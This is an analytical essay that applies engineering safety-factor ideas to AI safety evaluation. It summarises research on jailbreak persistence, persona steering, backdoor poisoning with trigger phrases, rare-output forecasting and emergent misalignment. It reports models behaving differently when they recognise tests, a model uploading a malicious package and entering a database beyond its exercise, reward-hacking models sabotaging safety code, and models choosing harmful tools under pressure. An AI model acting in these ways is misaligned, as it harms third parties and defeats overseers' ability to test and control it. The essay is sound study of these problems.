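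Repeated attempts can be enough to make a model comply with a harmful request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports 100 attempts at each of 50 harmful goals without any special attack. Manual inspection found at least one success for about 42 percent of the goals. A scoring rule that counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success gave 100 percent. The disposition's measured capacity thus depends heavily on how testers define failure.

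The number of attempts measures how many loads are applied, rather than the size of a single load. The tenth attempt is no stronger than the first and only adds another chance of success. This undermines the earlier example of a model that complies after sixty rewordings when users try at most ten. If each rewording has a 1 in 60 chance of success, the model takes sixty attempts on average to comply, which looks like a safety factor of 6. But it has a 15 percent chance of complying within the first ten.

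Sampling temperature is closer to a true load. This setting controls how readily the model departs from its highest-scoring words, and it changes the probability of failure on each attempt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) varies it in a method called Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, named after hardware tests that use harsh conditions to bring out failures sooner. Broadwater gave one small model, Gemma-3N-E4B, the same prompts 100 times each at three temperatures. The model failed 5.5 percent of the time at a temperature of 0, 6.8 percent at 0.7 and 7.6 percent at 1.0. The increase is small and most of the failure rate is already present at 0, so raising the temperature to find a breaking point would reveal little about what causes the failures.

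### Examples in the prompt

The number of examples in the prompt is more like a physical load. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues studied personas that models normally avoid, such as psychopathic or narcissistic ones. They put up to 128 examples of in-character answers in the prompt and measured how likely the model was to answer the next yes-or-no question in character. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but they also tested two other models of similar size.

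The probability followed an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly around 50 percent, then leveling off. Bigelow and colleagues also pushed the model toward the persona from inside, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal numbers, a technique called steering. The two influences added up on a scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the behavior divided by the probability of its absence:

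log-odds = b + c × Nᵏ + a × s

Here N is the number of examples, s is the strength of the steering, and k is less than 1, so each extra example adds less than the one before. The researchers fitted the other constants to each model's behavior. Across five personas, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

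If b is −6, c is 1 and k is 0.5 (invented values), the model shows the behavior 0.2 percent of the time with no examples, 5 percent with 9, 27 percent with 25 and 50 percent with 36. If a developer treats 50 percent as failure and expects users to supply at most 9 examples, the safety factor is 4. Steering that raises the log-odds by 2 lowers the failure point to 16 examples and the safety factor to 1.8. At the 50 percent threshold, the steering has the same effect as 20 examples, much as 100 megapascals of shear can be converted to an equivalent tension.

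This is good evidence that a disposition can have a load in the engineering sense, at least along some axes. However, the formula describes averages over many prompts and may be wrong for any particular one. Steering worked predictably only up to a certain strength, and on some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct, it had no clear effect. Answering questions in character is also very different from carrying out a harmful task.

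The effect of conversation length is harder to isolate because longer conversations usually contain more attempts and more examples. A curve of failures against length would combine their effects with any effect of length. Testers could separate them by padding short conversations with neutral material.

### Contrary training and the size of the model

Training can also work against a disposition. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to do this, but 100 were not, although the largest models were trained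 on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

The result also held for safety behavior. When the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the model complied with harmful requests containing the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

A thicker rope of the same steel holds more weight, but the larger model was no harder to corrupt than the smaller one, whether the dose is measured in documents or as a percentage of the training text. It took 250 documents to corrupt each model. Those documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter one, so the larger model's dose was about 22 times smaller as a percentage.

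Model size and training data mostly grew together in these experiments, so the experiments don't show the effect of size alone. The two smallest sizes were also trained on half and double the usual data, with similar results. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution by clean text. The dose also depends on more than the number of poisoned documents. When the researchers packed more poisoned examples into each training step, it took more of them in total to have the same effect.

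Souly and colleagues also continued training some poisoned models on clean text to see how long the effect of the poisoning lasted. In one model the effect faded faster at first than in another but was stronger by the end, and they remark that persistence "isn't even a 1-dimensional property."

Contrary training differs from the other candidates because it changes the model itself, so it is more like corrosion in a beam than weight on it. Its effect was also very local, since the fine-tuned model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

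### The missing common unit

Log-odds could serve as a common unit for all these loads, because testers can express any influence by how much it raises the log-odds of failure. But testers have to fit the conversions between influences separately for each model. In the equivalent stress formula, the coefficient 3 is the same for every metal the formula fits, so an engineer can state the load on a shaft before choosing the steel. If ten examples have the same effect as a little steering in one model and a lot of steering in another, nobody can state the load without first naming the model, but the interference integral needs a load distribution that means the same thing for every part.

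Feng and colleagues' results show the problem within a single axis. After 1,000 attempts on the Llama model, one attack method had succeeded on 99 percent of requests and another on 88 percent. On GPT-4.1-mini, the first method succeeded on 72 percent and the second on 89 percent. The first method came from training on a close relative of the Llama model, which probably explains the reversal. The severity of an attack therefore depends on how well it fits the model, whereas a one-ton weight puts the same load on every rope. The ranking of methods can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the method with the lower success rate on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

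Rankings of models are unstable too. Broadwater compared four models on about 225 prompts, first with three answers per prompt and then with up to 100. With more answers, some models that had looked equally safe differed by up to a factor of two in how often they failed, and the order of the models changed.

The kind of pressure on a model matters as well as the amount. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested models as agents with two tools, either of which could finish the task. The safe tool kept returning errors, and the instructions warned against the harmful one. The researchers applied six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, money and threats to the model's own survival, each at levels of intensity that they had defined themselves. Models used the harmful tool more as the pressure rose, which supports the idea of a load. But the rate of increase differed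 between models, and model families were sensitive to different kinds of pressure.

The researchers also replaced the harmful tools' alarming names with harmless-sounding ones, without changing what the tools did or the warnings about them. OpenAI's o4-mini then chose them 59.3 percent of the time, up from 15.8 percent. A tester who varied only the pressure would have missed this effect, much as the Tacoma designers missed flutter.

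### Two models, neither of them stronger

Suppose testers count a model as failed once half of a fixed set of harmful requests succeed. Model A fails after 30 attempts, or with 12 examples in the prompt. Model B fails after 20 attempts, or with 40 examples. The developer expects users to make 10 attempts and supply 4 examples.

Those users take up a third of A's capacity on each axis. For B they take up half of its capacity for attempts and a tenth of its capacity for examples. What happens when the two loads act together depends on the exponents in the buckling formula, which for these models nobody has measured. The table tries two possibilities:

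| Load that increases | Safety factor of A | Safety factor of B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts alone | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Examples alone | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Both together, if the shares add | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Both together, if their squares add | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Model A is safer against persistent users, and model B is safer against users who supply examples. Which model is safer against users who do both depends on the exponents. A regulator who required a safety factor of at least 2 on each axis would approve both models, although each might have a factor well below 2 when a user combines persistence with examples.

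Testers could test combinations of loads, as aircraft engineers did for panels. This is practical for two kinds of pressure, but the six in PropensityBench, at five levels each, would make 15,625 combinations for every model. The tests would also cover only the loads that someone had thought to include.

Another approach is to build a common scale. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) objects that a single propensity score depends on the mix of situations in the test, and proposes rating the situations themselves. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), places propensities on a scale from −3 to +3 and gives each task a band in which the model behaves as desired. A disposition can therefore fail in either direction and needs a margin on both sides. For example, a model too willing to answer beyond its knowledge invents facts, while one too unwilling declines questions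 it could have answered.

Such a scale would allow a safety margin, which is a difference, but not a safety factor, which is a ratio, because its zero is arbitrary. Suppose a model's willingness to answer is +1 and the upper edge of the band is +2. The ratio is 2 and the difference is 1. If the scale were renumbered to run from 0 to 6, the values would be 4 and 5, so the ratio would fall to 1.25 while the difference stayed at 1. Ratios of loads in tons are meaningful because zero tons means no load.

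## Whether the distributions can be known for an AI model

To calculate a probability of failure, an engineer needs an agreed unit for the load, and also needs to know how often each load occurs and how likely the part is to fail under it. Engineers can measure these frequencies and probabilities fairly well for steel and wind. AI developers have begun to adapt engineers' methods, with some success as long as the model receives the same kinds of input in use as in the test.

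### How engineers get their distributions

Laboratories measure a material's strength by cutting small standard samples, called coupons, from many batches and pulling each one until it breaks. Engineers rely on records for loads. Weather stations have logged wind speeds for decades, and scales set into roads weigh passing trucks.

The records are usually too short. A designer may need to know the gust that has a 1 in 500 chance of occurring in any year, when the nearest weather station has 40 years of data. Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate from such records. Its central theorem concerns the largest of many independent values, such as the strongest gust in a year. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that largest value approaches one of three families, whatever distribution the individual values follow. One family has a hard upper limit and another has a very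 heavy tail. The Gumbel distribution lies between them, and it gave the low-scatter part a failure rate 200 times the rate the bell curve gave.

Suppose the strongest gust of the year at some site follows a Gumbel distribution with a mean of 30 meters per second and a standard deviation of 4. The speed with a 1 in 50 chance of being exceeded in a year is then 40.4 meters per second, the 1 in 500 speed is 47.6 and the 1 in 5,000 speed is 54.8. Each tenfold step in rarity adds 7.2 meters per second, so an engineer can plot the recorded extremes on a suitable scale, draw a straight line through them and extend it to estimate rarer gusts.

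The line is a good guide only if future loads come from the same distribution as past ones, and engineers can't always count on this. Trucks have become heavier since many older bridges opened, and a station that has recorded only winter storms gives little information about hurricanes. But storm loads, at least, aren't chosen to exploit a building's weaknesses.

### What a developer would have to measure

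Every copy of an AI model is identical, so a developer can't measure scatter between copies the way an engineer measures scatter between coupons cut from a material. The variation comes from the inputs and from the random sampling of answers, so each input has its own probability of eliciting a failure, called its elicitation probability. The model's probability of failure is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often users send each input. Software engineers call the weights the operational profile, and a developer can estimate them from logs of past use or from a small trial release.

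A safety test typically has hundreds or thousands of queries, while widely used models receive billions a day. Using a thousand queries to predict a model's worst behavior in a billion is like using one day of wind records to predict the worst gust in 2,700 years.

### Extending the tail

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply extreme value theory to this gap. An ordinary test records only whether each query produced the unwanted behavior. They measure the elicitation probability p of every query, including queries that the model almost always refuses, and look at how p rises among the riskiest ones. Their Gumbel-tail method has four steps:

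1. Convert each elicitation probability into a score, −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, whereas p has to stay between 0 and 1.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest scores. If the tail is of the Gumbel type, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line: ln(share) = a × score + b.
3. Fit a and b to those ten points.
4. Set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives a forecast for the riskiest of n queries:

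score = −(ln n + b) / a

(The paper prints this last formula with the sign of b reversed, but the line above it there gives this version.)

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the tenth riskiest has 1 in a million. A test that sampled one answer per query would almost certainly have found nothing wrong. The two queries' scores are −2.22 and −2.63, and the shares of queries at least as risky are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. A line through these two points has slope a = −5.68 and intercept b = −19.52. For 100,000 queries, ln n is 11.51, so the forecast score for the riskiest query is −1.41, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of 1.7 percent.

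| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

The probabilities, written as powers of ten, have exponents of −6, −4, −2.7, −1.8 and −1.2, each about a third closer to zero than the one before. If the model gives one answer to each of 100,000 queries, the chance of at least one failure is about 12 percent. This is well above 1.7 percent because many slightly less risky queries add to it.

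The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the riskiest test query had an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, the same two-point line would give 1 in 3,000 for the riskiest of 100,000 queries, instead of 1 in 60. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured how likely four Claude models, all since superseded, were to give a particular harmful answer to each query. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast this probability for the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecast with the real value. Their baseline was a lognormal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries determine the shape of the tail.

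The table shows the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was off by a factor of ten:

| Quantity | Gumbel-tail | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Probability of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Larger test sets raised the error of the lognormal forecasts of the second quantity from 3.3 to 4.0. More data on ordinary queries doesn't help if the assumed distribution has the wrong shape in the tail.

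The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk of the worst query 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the lognormal method, whose underestimates also tended to be larger. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method overestimates the risk more often than not. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72 percent of cases. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A safety factor would have to allow for these errors.

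The method did better on larger probabilities. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. The forecasts for the riskiest query were off by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another experiment, they wrote 100,000 sets of developer instructions and gave a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the lognormal method. The researchers acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does when it can act.

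All these results depend on the test and deployment queries coming from the same distribution, and on nobody adapting their queries to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues state both limits. They extrapolated by less than a factor of 1,000, and they think forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That may be true, but nobody has checked a forecast at that scale, and the method doesn't test whether one of the other two extreme-value families would fit better.

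### Outputs too rare to sample

If a model always chooses its highest-scoring word, a given input either produces the unwanted output or doesn't, so there are no small elicitation probabilities to extrapolate. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this case and named the general problem low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how likely a model is to produce an output that random sampling would almost never find, given an exactly specified distribution of inputs. They were concerned that an input can be very rare in testing and become common later, especially if someone is looking for it.

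The researchers used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, such as strings of random English words. The targets were single words that the model would produce between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They established the true rates with 4.3 billion runs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution altered to make the target more likely, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the altered distribution makes every triggering input 10,000 times as common, and 50 of the 65,536 runs produce the target. Each success then counts as one ten-thousandth, and the estimate is about 1 in 13 million. The other approach fits a distribution to the model's internal numbers and extends it into the tail. One version splits the internal state from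 each run into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This is valid only if the two parts are independent, the same assumption engineers make about load and capacity.

Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, importance sampling has to find at least one input that triggers the output, so it is likely to fail where such inputs are hardest to find.

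*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) repeats the same test with a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million could be split into eight steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance once the previous step has happened. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the pairing method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the pairing method won because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest targets, which would be the most dangerous error in a safety case.

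Even the true values in this test are uncertain. An output with a probability of 1 in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which leaves a standard error of about half the estimate. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification. No one has shown that the methods work on a full-sized model, on ordinary prompts, or on behavior that takes more than one word.

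### Giving a range

A developer who can't justify a single distribution could report a range instead, as an engineer might when unable to choose between a normal and a Gumbel load. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) start with a set of prior beliefs, update each one with the same test results, and report the highest and lowest resulting estimates. For four models on coding and reading tasks, the expected probability of completing the next task correctly was between about 0.80 and 0.87. At those rates, a model has an 11 to 25 percent chance of completing ten independent tasks in a row.

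A model's success rate can depend heavily on its operational profile, the mix of tasks it is given. GPT-4o answered 91 percent of questions correctly on one reading test and 55 percent on another. If 90 percent of its work resembles the easier test, its overall success rate is 87 percent. If 90 percent resembles the harder one, the rate is 59 percent. The same change lowers Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate only from 89 to 85 percent. The failures here are ordinary mistakes, and they are far more frequent than anyone would accept for dangerous behavior.

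The range covers only doubt about the prior beliefs. In a simulation with 1,900 test results and a true success rate of 58.6 percent, the central estimates ran from 57.4 to 58.2 percent, all below the true rate, even with the correct operational profile. The wider 90 percent interval did include the true value. The method also assumes that each task starts in a fresh session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that agents with memory, whose early actions affect later ones, need a different kind of model.

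### Changing use and deliberate attack

A model's operational profile changes as people find new uses for it. In the worked forecast, the model fails about once in 750,000 answers on average. If 1 percent of its traffic came to resemble the riskiest of the 100,000 queries, it would fail about once in 6,000. This could happen without any change to the model, even if the original forecast had been perfect for the original traffic. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the measurements on live traffic, which would let a developer update the forecast as use shifts.

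Attackers are harder to deal with because they choose their inputs. Ordinary users send the query with a 1 in 60 chance of success only by accident, one time in 100,000. An attacker who finds it can make it their whole operational profile, and by sending it repeatedly has an even chance of success after about 41 attempts.

An attacker aims at the weak points, so load and capacity are no longer independent. A moderate correlation more than doubled the failure rate of the 40-ton part, and a determined attacker can raise it much further. Engineers who design safes and locks face the same problem. Records of natural loads, such as weather, don't cover a burglar's methods, so these engineers have people attack the product and measure how long it holds.

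### Models that recognize tests

Load and capacity can also depend on each other because of the test itself. Language models sometimes recognize that they are probably being tested, and developers now look for signs of this in both a model's written reasoning and its internal numbers. *Evaluation Awareness* summarizes what Anthropic published about its April 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview. It reports that in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main set of behavioral tests, the internal numbers indicated that the model privately considered that it might be in a test.

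Other 2026 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, describe the same tendency but give no comparable figure. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 says it recognizes a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic (2026) calls test recognition in Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 significant and says that these models don't always put it into words. Counting only what a model writes will therefore miss some cases.

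The error from test recognition depends on which tests the model recognizes. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 real cases but in only 1 of every 100,000 cases that it treats as tests. If it recognizes a random 29 percent of the tests, the measured rate is about 1 in 13,500, which is close to the true rate. But the clearest written signs that Mythos Preview recognized a test appeared mainly in the most extreme scenarios and in those designed to look like tests. If the model recognized 90 percent of the extreme scenarios, the measured rate for them would be about 1 in 53,000, more than five times too low.

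In the test, the heaviest loads would therefore tend to be applied to an unusually well-behaved model. Similarly, if a crew saved its best ropes for the inspector's heaviest lifts, the inspector would measure a much lower failure rate than customers would see with ordinary ropes.

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that some Volkswagen diesels contained software that recognized the official emissions test and fully switched on the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a language model can come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

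### When the simulation was real

Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

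Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic then showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems. The model had clearly made that judgment about 1 percent of the time during the incident. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever allowed the task to continue.

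In another experiment, Anthropic reran the model from a point just before it committed to the upload and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of runs, with or without the added evidence. When the output included a line explicitly identifying the host as live on the public internet, the model stopped pursuing the upload by its original route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it.

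Anthropic also built a simulated version of the situation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models did so only when they stated, correctly, that the environment was fake. This makes the figures hard to apply to real use. A model that could always tell real systems from simulated ones might have a rate of harm close to zero on real systems, but the high rate could apply there too if the model can mistake a real system for a simulated one, as Mythos 5 claimed it had.

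To measure separate rates for cases the model treats as real and cases it treats as simulated, and to estimate how often it confuses the two, a developer would need to know which kind of case the model thinks it is in, and the model's own account isn't reliable. When Anthropic interrupted the Mythos 5 transcript to ask about real-world harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13 percent of the time. That rose to 27 percent when Anthropic promised to keep the answer private.

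There is also no agreed set of inputs over which to average. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, and found three incidents across six runs, or about 1 in 24,000. It then found a fourth incident, a single run, among transcripts the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is seven runs in all, or about 1 in 69 million. In the simulated version, the rate for Mythos 5 was 82 percent. Each rate is correct for its own set of inputs, but none is the rate for a future deployment. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions in its simulation, such as an impossible task or unclear permission, arise in real use.

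Anthropic's tests before release had never combined an exercise that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the setting was real. They now do, but developers can add a test for a gap only after someone has found it. The model can also take unauthorized actions without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model again took unauthorized actions.

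An engineer who discovered a new source of load would widen the load distribution and recalculate the safety factor. Anthropic had no such calculation to revise when it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to its increased uncertainty after the incidents.

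## Whether capacity declines gradually

A safety factor describes a part on the day someone tested it. The mine rope's factor of 6 is still useful at the next inspection because ropes usually lose strength a few wires at a time. If ropes could lose almost all their strength within a fortnight, a factor of 6 measured on Monday would be a poor guide to the rope's strength on Friday. Some parts do behave like that, and so do some AI models when developers train them further.

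### Cracks that grow at a known rate

Metal fatigue is the usual example of gradual decline. A load much too small to break a part can still lengthen a crack in it slightly, every time the load comes on. In the early 1960s Paul Paris and others found that the growth follows a power law, now called the Paris law:

growth per load cycle = C × (ΔK)ᵐ

Here ΔK is the range of the stress intensity, which measures how hard the load pulls at the tip of the crack. For a crack through the middle of a wide plate it is

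ΔK = Δσ × √(πa)

where Δσ is the swing in stress during each cycle and a is half the length of the crack. Engineers get C and m from tests on the material. The plate breaks when the stress intensity reaches the material's fracture toughness, which they also measure.

Take a steel plate whose stress rises from zero to 100 megapascals and falls back in each cycle. Round figures for structural steel are m = 3, C = 10⁻¹¹ (with a in meters and stress in megapascals) and a toughness of 50. The plate then breaks when a reaches 0.080 meters, so the critical crack is 159 millimeters long. Suppose inspectors can reliably find a crack of 4 millimeters, for which a is 0.002. Adding up the growth between those two lengths gives

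cycles = 2 × (1/√0.002 − 1/√0.0796) / (C × (100 × √π)³) ≈ 676,000

| Crack length | Cycles left | Safety factor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 676,000 | 3.5 |
| 8 mm | 441,000 | 3.5 |
| 20 mm | 232,000 | 2.8 |
| 40 mm | 127,000 | 2.0 |
| 80 mm | 52,000 | 1.4 |
| 159 mm | 0 | 1.0 |

(The factor starts at 3.5 because this steel deforms permanently at 350 megapascals, with or without a short crack.)

At 1,000 cycles a day, the crack takes about 22 months to grow from detectable to critical, so inspecting every 11 months gives inspectors two chances to find it. If the stress is 10 percent higher than assumed, the crack still takes about 498,000 cycles, or 16 months, which is longer than the inspection interval.

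The plate's final break is sudden. Engineers can accept this because they can measure the crack, they know roughly how fast it grows, and they know the length at which the plate fails.

### Shells that buckle early

Rocket tanks are thin-walled cylinders that have to carry weight from above. For a perfect metal cylinder, theory puts the buckling stress at about

0.605 × E × t / r

where E is the stiffness of the metal, t the thickness of the wall and r the radius. An aluminum cylinder with a radius of 1 meter and a 2-millimeter wall should buckle at 85 megapascals, under a load of about 108 metric tons.

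Real cylinders buckle well before that. NASA's *Buckling Test and Analysis of the 8-Foot-Diameter Sandwich Composite Cylinder Test Article* attributes this to small imperfections in the shell's shape and in how the load is applied. A dent no deeper than the wall's thickness can remove more than half of the capacity. Warner Koiter showed in 1945 that the first small imperfections reduce capacity the most. For a cylinder like this one, the loss grows roughly with the square root of a small imperfection's size, so a dent a hundredth as deep still causes about a tenth of the loss. A short fatigue crack, by contrast, barely weakens the plate.

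Engineers in the 1960s had no computers that could calculate the effect of each dent. They collected the results of many buckling tests and drew a curve underneath them. NASA's design guideline SP-8007 gives the curve as a knockdown factor, the fraction of the theoretical load that a designer may count on:

knockdown factor = 1 − 0.901 × (1 − e^(−√(r/t) / 16))

The example cylinder has a radius 500 times its wall thickness. The square root of 500 is 22.4, and a sixteenth of that is 1.40. Since e^(−1.40) is 0.247, the knockdown factor is 1 − 0.901 × 0.753, or 0.32. The designer may therefore count on only 35 of the 108 tons, and then applies an ordinary safety factor to the 35. The knockdown factor is lower for shells that are thinner relative to their radius, falling from 0.58 when the radius is 100 times the thickness to 0.18 when it is 1,500 times.

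A safety factor can still work when capacity drops abruptly, provided engineers have broken enough similar parts to know how large the drop can be. The method is less reliable when new parts differ from those tested. Eberlein (2019) noted that launch vehicle designers were still using guidelines some fifty years old, although materials, structures and manufacturing had changed. NASA's Shell Buckling Knockdown Factor project set out to replace the old curve with simulations that include the imperfections, and to check the simulations by crushing large cylinders, including a composite one eight feet across in December 2017. The 2020 revision of NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (SP-8007) brings the project's results together for designers. For some modern stiffened cylinders, simulations give much higher knockdown factors than the old formula, which allows lighter rockets.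 The shells are still sensitive to dents, but engineers now know more about how a given dent affects them.

Steel can lose its toughness abruptly too. Many ordinary steels stretch before they break in warm weather but snap with hardly any stretching in the cold, and the change happens over a few tens of degrees. In January 1943 the new tanker *Schenectady* cracked almost in two while moored in calm water in Portland, Oregon. A higher safety factor on the load is a poor defense against this kind of failure. Engineers instead put the margin on temperature, by choosing a steel that turns brittle only well below the coldest temperature the structure will meet.

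### Narrow training, broad misalignment

Use alone doesn't wear out an AI model, but further training changes its parameters, and developers and their customers often fine-tune models. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. The model unexpectedly began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as recommending crimes. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

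The size of the effect depended on the questions. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the original team found misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the same insecure code was presented as material for a security course.

Other training data can have a stronger effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent.

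Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed success. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code. They trained each model twice, with different random seeds, and compared it with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned than their copies both times, and three others did so once. In a second experiment, however, training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models.

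In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They scored how much each model's behavior worsened as a share of how much it could have worsened, from 0 for no change to 1 for the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, since it also did 6.7 points worse on ordinary tests. Qwen's low score may reflect the training method rather than a sturdier disposition, because the researchers trained a small add-on to each model, and in Qwen the add-on left an important pathway untouched in 48 of the 64 layers.

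The two studies' findings on size may be compatible. Schreiber and Goldstein found larger models more susceptible, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship. But the consistent cases in the first study all had more than 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in the second had 70 billion. In both studies, insecure code did little to most smaller models. In the second, it produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across the eight models on Betley's eight questions, although the same models had become noticeably more discriminatory.

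Training can also produce broad misalignment without any examples of bad answers. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning (which rewards success) on coding exercises from Anthropic's own training program. When the model learned to cheat, its scores on unrelated tests of misbehavior got sharply worse at about the same time. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12 percent of trials. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model trained by reinforcement learning alone that learned to cheat, and sometimes found new ways to cheat in new settings, but did not become misaligned more broadly.

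The same dataset can leave one model nearly unchanged and severely damage another, so a developer can't reuse one model's knockdown factor for another the way rocket designers did with similar shells.

### Looking for the jump

The results so far come from comparing a model before and after training. To find out whether the change was gradual, researchers have to save copies of the model during training and test each one.

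Schreiber and Goldstein did this during a training run of about 40 steps, each on 128 examples. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap between the model and its securely trained copy stayed near zero until step 8, or about 1,000 examples, and then widened quickly. By step 8 the model had learned 93 percent of the insecure coding skill. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the skill. Stopping early never achieved both for the medical advice, where misalignment appeared when the models had learned only about 39 percent of the task.

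"Near zero" here means too small to be statistically significant in 720 answers, so some drift may have begun earlier. The timing also varied by chance. On the same data, Qwen3-235B was still safe at step 24 with one random seed but only until step 12 with the other. Fatigue lives also vary, but engineers have measured how much.

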